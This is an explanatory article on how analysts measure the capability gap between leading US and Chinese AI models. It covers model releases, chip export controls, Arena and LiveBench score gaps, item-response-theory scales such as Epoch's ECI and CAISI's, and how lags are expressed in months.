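# Measuring the capability gap between leading US and Chinese AI models

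## The models, their makers and the conflicting estimates

The capability gap between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between what the best American and Chinese AI models can do at a given date. Most of these models are large language models, which take in text, and increasingly images, and produce text, computer code or commands for other software. Companies in both countries have released new models every few months since late 2024, and government agencies, research groups and journalists keep trying to measure the gap. Its size bears on whether US restrictions on selling computer chips to China are working, and on how much American companies can slow down out of caution without losing their lead. It also bears on whether the two governments would accept common limits on AI, because a government that believes it is behind may weigh such limits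 differently from one that believes it is ahead.

### The companies

In the United States, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk's company xAI (called SpaceXAI in some 2026 reports) also build models near the top in capability.

Four Chinese companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, makes models of the same name. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Z.ai, which many reports still call Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen. Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi also release models.

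These companies get their computing power from different sources. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced chips from the American firm Nvidia, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips.

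Popularity is a poor guide to who is ahead. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, a Korean article on how Chinese firms obtain chips, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words) on OpenRouter in the second week of November 2026, more than any other model. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. V4.1 Flash is very cheap, which probably explains much of its popularity there.

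### Five terms

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, and the US and Chinese frontiers are the best models from each country at that date. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), it stood ninth. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had released newer models in the meantime.

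An **open-weight model** is one that anybody may download and run. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them has a working copy of the model. Chinese companies and newspapers often call such models "open source", but in AI the phrase mainly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. The training data and method usually stay private. Some open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the November releases, the download is about 1.56 terabytes and running the model takes a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards. Very large commercial operators also need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

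Most leading Chinese models have open weights and most leading American ones do not, though this has been changing. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top "Max" series. Three months later it previewed the successor, Qwen4-Max, without releasing weights, a parameter count or benchmark scores, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Open weights matter for measurement because outside testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but can use a closed one only through its maker's service.

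A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks, with a way of marking the answers, that testers use to score models. A model's score can change a great deal with the test conditions. For example, OhmyNews cites results from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 56.3 without tools and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 36.8. When both can search the web and run code, DeepSeek's model scores 63.9 and Anthropic's 63.6. Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one index, as Artificial Analysis did for the ranking that put Kimi K3 third.

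**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer's chips perform in training a model. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reach and the length of the run gives an estimate. An Nvidia H100, for years a standard training chip, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Most training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities from huge amounts of data. Post-training then refines how the model does particular tasks. More compute generally produces a better model, but the size of the improvement varies because developers also find better methods.

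**Export controls** are legal limits on what a company may send abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China since 2022, and the H100 is among the chips that need a licence. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a note by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, describes how those rules arguably left Chinese companies able to rent time on the same chips in a data centre in a third country.

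BIS restricted that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. (The announcement, BIS (2026), refers to "super intelligence" chips; US government documents of late 2026 use that term for AI.) According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of chip power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, which would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days at an assumed 40 per cent of peak speed.

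The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if a data centre later starts using them for such customers. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and VOA reports that BIS will decide case by case. So the rule came too late to have much effect on the training of any model released by the end of November 2026.

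### Two years of releases

The table pairs the main Chinese releases with leading American models that customers could use at about the same time. The pairing is based only on date, so paired models may not be equally capable.

| Date | Chinese release | Leading US models at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
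| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Fable 5 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 2026 | Hy4 (Tencent), Qwen4-Max (Alibaba), GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

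DeepSeek-V3 was a general-purpose model. R1, which followed within a month, was a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working at length before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does. R1's release disrupted stock markets around the world, largely because the model seemed nearly as capable as American models at a much lower cost.

A lag counted in months depends on which release date is used. DeepSeek (2026) lists a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the general release of V4-Pro on 13 August, nearly sixteen weeks later. Four weeks after that, on 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new family, with 552 billion parameters, of which only 16 billion are active while it writes its output. The company said that V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed, and that it would send customers' V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready.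 DeepSeek updated Flash in October, but its release list shows no V4.1-Pro up to that point, so a comparison made that autumn with "DeepSeek's best model" was a comparison with the smallest model in the V4.1 family.

Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro in two stages, opening it to users of its own service on 23 October and releasing the weights on 4 November. Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised to release its weights later. It conceded that Hy4 was still far behind the top closed models, which developers do not often volunteer in a launch announcement.

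Alibaba followed its bare preview of Qwen4-Max with a fuller release in the week of 19 November, emphasising economy. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a round-up of the month by the state news agency Xinhua, cites tests in which the model used 35 per cent fewer tokens than its predecessor in its high-effort mode and cost about 60 per cent less per task. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. It builds on an existing model, though Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

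Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, but *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, says the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one) and thought the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, six months apart, but a person familiar with the company told Reuters that K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027.

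Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, announced two forms of one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

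Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, expects the gap to widen in the near term. He also thinks the shift to domestic chips could leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions in the long run. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

### The estimates

Estimates of China's lag published in 2026 included 3 per cent, four to seven months, eight months and nine months. Press coverage varied about as much. In mid-September an Associated Press story, published by The Korea Times as *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". By late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the lag could grow to nine months.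 It also cited estimates of three to six months from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Some of this spread may reflect real changes in the gap, since American companies released several strong models between the two articles. But the figures also measure different things, and there is no fixed rate for converting a percentage into months.

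## Gaps in test scores: percentages, rankings and common scales

A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test or index. Writers give it in points or as a percentage of one of the two scores. To compare countries, they normally use the highest-scoring model from each. Stanford University put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the Bloomberg news company, put it at 3 per cent in September. The two figures come from tests with very little in common, and their similarity is a coincidence.

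### Votes on Arena

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) takes its figure from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns thousands of these votes into ratings on a scale like Elo, the rating system used in chess, where only the difference between two ratings means anything. If one model stands *d* points above another, then, leaving ties aside, its expected share of the votes between them is

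1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

Two models with equal ratings should split the votes evenly, and a model 400 points ahead should win ten votes for every one it loses. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published gaps.

| Date | Top US model | Top Chinese model | Gap in points | Published percentage | Votes the US model should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | – | over 85% |
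| January 2024 | – | – | 103 | 9.26% | 64% |
| February 2025, 2025 edition | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
| February 2025, 2026 edition | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The 9.26 and 1.70 per cent figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart drawn from the same data, gives the January 2024 gap in points. The 2023 figures come from Fortune's (2026) coverage of the next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That edition reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, by 2.7 per cent, and describes the gap between the countries as "effectively closed".

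The two editions give different figures for February 2025. The first has a Google model in the lead and DeepSeek 23 points behind, while the second has OpenAI's o1 in the lead and DeepSeek-R1 only 5 points behind. This may be partly because the later edition used ratings with "style control", which discounts votes a model wins through the length or formatting of its answers. By either figure, the gap grew between February 2025 and March 2026. "Effectively closed" fairly describes the fall since 2023, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the gap was still shrinking.

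The percentages have no useful meaning, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but Stanford's 2.7 per cent would become 1.6 per cent. There is also no fixed rule about which score to divide by. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI gives the top closed model's 49-point lead over the top open-weight model as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another, apparently because one calculation divides by the higher score and the other by the lower.

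The share of votes is easier to interpret. A 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the Chinese model's answer about four times in nine. That is close, but it only measures which answers visitors like. Many everyday requests are probably easy enough for any leading model, so votes on them split nearly evenly even if the models differ widely on hard tasks. Visitors can also prefer a wrong answer that reads well. Singh and colleagues (2025), in a critique that Stanford HAI summarises, add that votes can depend on the order and length of the answers, and that a developer may be able to test several variants of a model privately before choosing one. They also found that training on additional Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena.

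### Marks on LiveBench

Bloomberg Intelligence uses LiveBench, a benchmark in which software marks each response against a known answer. The overall score is an average over categories such as reasoning, coding and mathematics. According to Stanford HAI, LiveBench's organisers periodically add new questions from unfamiliar sources so that the questions are unlikely to have appeared in models' training data.

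The gap on this measure fell quickly in 2026. It was 15 per cent earlier in the year, about 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, a Bloomberg story on the report of 5 October. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives a June figure of 6 per cent and links it to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had topped a global ranking for agentic coding (programming that a model carries out over many steps with software tools).

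The 3 per cent comes from two scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model had 83.4, so the difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of either score. The same two scores support other descriptions. If a score is roughly the share of available marks, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 marks in every hundred and Anthropic's lost 16.6, which means that DeepSeek's made about 14 per cent more errors. A third comparison uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

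- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 81.1 / 18.9 = 4.29
- Anthropic's best model: 83.4 / 16.6 = 5.02
- Ratio: 1 to 1.17

The Chinese model trailed by 3 per cent, made 14 per cent more errors, and had odds of success about 15 per cent lower. All three figures are correct. Someone who has to find and repair a model's mistakes would probably care most about the difference in errors.

Changing the questions is one of LiveBench's strengths, but it also means that the figures for January and September may describe different tests. Harder questions tend to produce larger percentage gaps, for reasons shown in the arithmetic below, so a change of questions could change the gap even if neither country released a model. The new Chinese releases in June and September probably did narrow the gap somewhat, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 15 to 3 per cent they account for.

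China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports both Bloomberg's 3 per cent and Stanford's 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg's figure is a share of marks on questions with known answers, while Stanford's is a share of a rating whose zero is arbitrary, so neither can be used to check the other.

### Ceilings, best models and weights

A test stops separating good models once most of them score near the maximum. Stanford HAI compared the best American and Chinese scores on four older benchmarks at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024:

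| Benchmark | Subject | Gap, end of 2023 (percentage points) | Gap, end of 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | university-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Chinese models improved a great deal that year, but the American models also had less and less room to improve on these tests, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. By early 2026, the top scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, were also close together. In the ranking that Stanford HAI reproduces, the top fifteen models all score between 87 and 91.2 per cent. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, is third with 89.3 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a year later and which few people would consider less capable.

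Comparing only the best model from each country leaves out the rest. When The Straits Times reported the 3 per cent gap, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was sixth on LiveBench, and three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. An average over each country's best five models would have reflected how many strong developers each country has, and would probably have shown China further behind. The single best model is the right measure of what a country can do at all, but it is noisy. The highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck, and a country with more contenders has more chances of getting a lucky high score.

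Which Chinese model is best also depends on the test. DeepSeek had the highest Chinese score on LiveBench in September, but China Daily reports that some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot scored above DeepSeek on Artificial Analysis's composite tests.

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) uses an early version of the company's Intelligence Index, which combined seven benchmarks. The choice of tests and weights in such an index can change the gap a lot, and no weighting is neutral, since equal weights are also a choice. If an American model scores 80 in coding and 90 in mathematics, and a Chinese model scores 60 and 90, equal weights give totals of 85 and 75, a gap of 12 per cent. If coding counts for only a quarter, the totals are 87.5 and 82.5, and the gap is 6 per cent.

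In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The 18-point gap is 28 per cent of the American score, or 38 per cent of the Chinese one. If the index were a share of tasks solved, which is only roughly true, the American model's odds of solving a task would be about 2.1 times the Chinese model's. The equivalent ratio on LiveBench in September was 1.17.

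Between those two comparisons, Anthropic released a stronger model, the tests changed, and Artificial Analysis revised its method in the weeks before the second. Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, which include Omniscience, a measure of how often a model makes things up. The revision may well improve the index, because invented facts matter to users. But scores from before and after it aren't directly comparable, because the difference between them reflects both progress in the models and the change in method.

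### Item response theory

Examiners have long faced a similar problem when comparing pupils who sat different exams, some harder than others. Item response theory is a statistical method for making such comparisons. Researchers now apply it to AI by treating models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

The simplest version gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*, on the same scale. The probability *p* that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

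*p* = *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit above that difficulty succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88 per cent.

The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties from a table of which models solved which tasks. A computer adjusts all the values together until the predicted probabilities fit the results as closely as possible. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models and tasks connect them.

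The method gives a distance between models that doesn't depend on task difficulty. Under the formula, a model's odds of solving a task are e<sup>*θ* − *δ*</sup>. Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels the difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference in their abilities, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. The next table shows the score gaps when model A has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 0.

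| Task difficulty | Model A solves | Model B solves | Gap in percentage points | B's shortfall as a share of A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 0 (medium) | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 | 32% |
| 3 (hard) | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 | 60% |

The models are equally far apart in every row, with A's odds always 2.7 times B's. Yet B's score is 3, 32 or 60 per cent lower than A's, depending on the test. Percentage gaps grow as questions get harder, so changing the questions can change them. The gap in points, by contrast, is largest on tasks of medium difficulty and shrinks as tasks get easier or harder.

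A fuller version adds a slope parameter, *α*, so that *p* = *σ*(*α*(*θ* − *δ*)). The slope describes how sharply a test separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. With a slope of 0.5, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 62 per cent of the time; with a slope of 3, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Real tests differ in this way, so adding the slope usually improves the fit. However, the ratio between two models' odds then varies from test to test, so a distance on the scale no longer corresponds to a single odds ratio.

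### The Epoch Capabilities Index and CAISI's scale

Two organisations publish scales of this kind that cover both countries' models. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. The other scale comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. CAISI (2026) used it to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro.

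Ho and colleagues work with scores on whole benchmarks. They predict a model's score as *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the slope. The slope reflects how varied the benchmark's tasks are. It is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a narrow range of capability. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope. The 2025 version fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

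The fit determines only relative positions. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive number and dividing the slopes by that number. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gap of 20 ECI points equals the distance between those two models.

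Percentages of an ECI score are therefore as meaningless as percentages of an Arena rating. In the ECI scores of 1 September 2026, which Epoch AI published with an analysis of the American frontier, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 and Kimi K3 has 157.3, a difference of 3 per cent. If the scale's anchors had been set at 30 and 50, the same 5.2-point gap would have been 8 per cent.

CAISI uses the version without a slope parameter because it is simple and predicts results well. In the May 2026 evaluation, CAISI fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities into points similar to chess ratings. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three, and a 400-point lead by about ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91 per cent of the time. If the weaker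 model solves a task 10 per cent of the time, the stronger one solves it 53 per cent of the time.

| | ECI | CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scores on whole benchmarks | Results on individual tasks |
| Slope | Separate for each benchmark | The same for every task |
| Weights | No set balance between fields | Equal for five fields, and for benchmarks within a field |
| Test conditions | Epoch AI's own tests plus outside results, with varying set-ups | Controlled by CAISI |
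| Size of a unit | 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | 400 points mean about tenfold odds |
| Published margin of error | 90% interval | 95% interval |

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. That choice is much like the ones behind Artificial Analysis's index, so item response theory doesn't remove the need for judgement about what to count. The ECI has no explicit field weights, but fields with many popular benchmarks tend to have more influence on it.

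CAISI's and Arena's points are both often called Elo, but they measure different things. Arena's 39-point gap in March 2026 reflects the chance of winning a vote, while GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's evaluation reflects the odds of solving a task.

Epoch AI's September scores show the gap between US and Chinese models over time on one scale. Each row compares the highest-scoring model each country had released by that date. Gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

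| Date | US frontier | Chinese frontier | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| 6 November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | 10.3 |
| 16 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 8.9 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

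Stanford called the gap effectively closed as of March 2026, but on the ECI the gap that month was one of the widest since R1. The results also differed in June, when GLM-5.2 helped to reduce Bloomberg's LiveBench gap from 9 to 6 per cent but didn't move the Chinese frontier on the ECI, where it scored 152.0, below Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max from May. Kimi K3 raised that frontier a month after GLM-5.2.

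The ECI series also has limitations. The September data contain no ByteDance model, although a ByteDance model was China's best on Arena in March. The US frontier includes OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation for each answer and cost more. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, against 158.7 for ordinary GPT-5.5, and that 3-point difference is large relative to a US-China gap of 3 to 10 points.

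Other measures also differ on the trend. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the gap was widening in CAISI's results but roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index. The two use different tests and different scales, so the difference alone doesn't show which is more accurate.

### Specialised models and margins of error

Both scales assume that one number can stand for everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. To see how much error it causes, they compared predicted scores with actual ones. The predictions accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on benchmarks with more than 40. So most of the variation between models on a typical benchmark follows a single scale.

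The exceptions differed by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. If Chinese developers as a group likewise put more effort into some abilities than American ones do, a single score would average out the difference and could still fit the data well overall.

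Ho and colleagues also tested how well their scale predicts time horizons, which are measured separately by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models with a published time horizon to find the relationship with capability, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. Predictions from their scale had an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Predictions from individual benchmarks with enough data had a median *R*² of 0.62.

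LiveBench's *R*² was below zero, so predictions based on it were less accurate than guessing the average. This is some evidence against treating Bloomberg's 3 per cent as a measure of the ability to do long tasks. But the check used few models and 2025 data, and LiveBench's questions keep changing.

Finally, every score on these scales has a margin of error. These are Epoch AI's figures for some of the leading models on 1 September 2026:

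| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |

The intervals are several points wide, and neighbouring models from the same country are often less than a point apart, so the data don't establish whether Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.8 Max was better, or which of the three American models led. CAISI's scale has the same difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scores 749 ± 46, so their intervals overlap. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 mini and the April version of DeepSeek's model are practically level. Arena's top fifteen models in early 2026 spanned about 46 points, and Stanford HAI notes that many of their intervals overlapped.

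A gap between the countries is easier to establish than the order of the models within each country. If the errors are independent, the 5.2-point difference between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is about twice its standard error, so Kimi K3 was very probably behind. Their intervals overlap only between 159.3 and 159.7, so the two models could be equal only if Claude Fable 5 were near the bottom of its range and Kimi K3 near the top of its own. The size of the gap is much less certain. Again assuming independent errors, its 90 per cent interval runs from about 1 point to 9.

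## What it means to be some months behind

A lag in months is easier to picture than a gap in index points, and it lets people compare results from tests with different scales. But "six months behind" can mean several things. One analyst calculated lags for the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, that ranged from about a month and a half to 11 months, depending on the index and the kind of lag.

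### Looking back and looking forward

The **backward-looking lag** is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. It depends only on models that already exist. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), which contains the Kimi K3 calculations, says that people usually mean this lag. The **forward-looking lag** is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. It is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI will speed up its own development.

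If both countries improve steadily, two divisions give the two lags:

backward-looking lag = gap in points / leader's rate of progress

forward-looking lag = gap in points / follower's rate of progress

Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead and gains 14 points a year. The leader was at the follower's present level six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. If the follower also gains 14 points a year, it will reach the leader's present level in six months, and the two lags are equal. The follower will need 8.4 months if it gains only 10 points a year, or four months if it gains 21.

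The backward-looking and forward-looking lags differed a great deal in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 7th, and it scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI. The best Chinese model at the time, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 144.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached almost exactly that level at the end of March, so the backward-looking lag was a little over four months. No Chinese model scored as high as GPT-5 until Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, so the forward-looking lag from 7 August was eight months.

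The backward-looking lag also ignores how far ahead the leader is. If GPT-5 had scored 170 instead of 150, Alibaba's model would still have matched Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, and the backward-looking lag would still have been about four months. But catching up with GPT-5 would have taken much longer. So the backward-looking lag is a good measure of how dated Chinese models are, but a poor guide to how long American companies could pause before China caught up. Working that out requires a forward-looking estimate, which is as uncertain as any forecast.

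### Counting from one release to another

In practice, a country's best score stays flat until one of its developers releases a better model, so a chart of it looks like a staircase. A new Chinese model usually scores between two American ones, and the analyst has to decide which of the two to count the months from.

DeepSeek-R1 is a simple example. These scores come from an edition of the ECI with data up to December 2025. They are a few tenths of a point lower than the September 2026 scores for the same models, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as new results come in.

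| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 |

Counting from o1-mini gives a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. That is probably too long, because o1-mini was weaker than R1, so OpenAI must have reached R1's level later. Counting from o1 gives 34 days, or 1.1 months, which is probably too short, because o1 was already better than R1.

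Interpolation gives an answer between the two. R1 scored 2.9 points above o1-mini, and o1 scored 5.8 points above o1-mini, so R1 was about halfway between the two American models. Halfway through the 96 days between their releases is the end of October 2024, 2.7 months before R1's release. This calculation assumes that OpenAI improved at a steady rate between September and December, which outsiders can't check.

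All three answers use the same scores and dates, but the largest is nearly four times the smallest. The choice between them matters most when the American models on either side are far apart in time.

### Epoch AI's estimate of seven months

Epoch AI used the same edition of the index to compare US and Chinese models from 2023 onwards. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

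The analysis uses models that had their country's highest ECI score when they came out. It excludes the earliest from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. The gap on any given day is the time since the leading American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, with scores within one point counted as equal. The seven months is the average of these daily gaps.

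Taken literally, the rule would give R1 a lag of about 1.1 months, because o1-mini, which R1 beat, was the leading American model until o1 replaced it on 17 December. That is well below the published minimum of four months, so Epoch AI probably counts from the release date of the last American model that the Chinese one matched. This method gives 4.3 months for R1 and 4.0 months for Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model, which came out in July 2025, four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also fits the maximum, since a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it.

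If that reading is right, the analysis consistently uses the longer of the two possible counts. Counting from the first American model to pull ahead would give a shorter average from the same data.

Averaging over every day, rather than only release days, also raises the figure, because the lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model reduces it. The seven-month average is therefore not directly comparable to a model's lag on its launch day.

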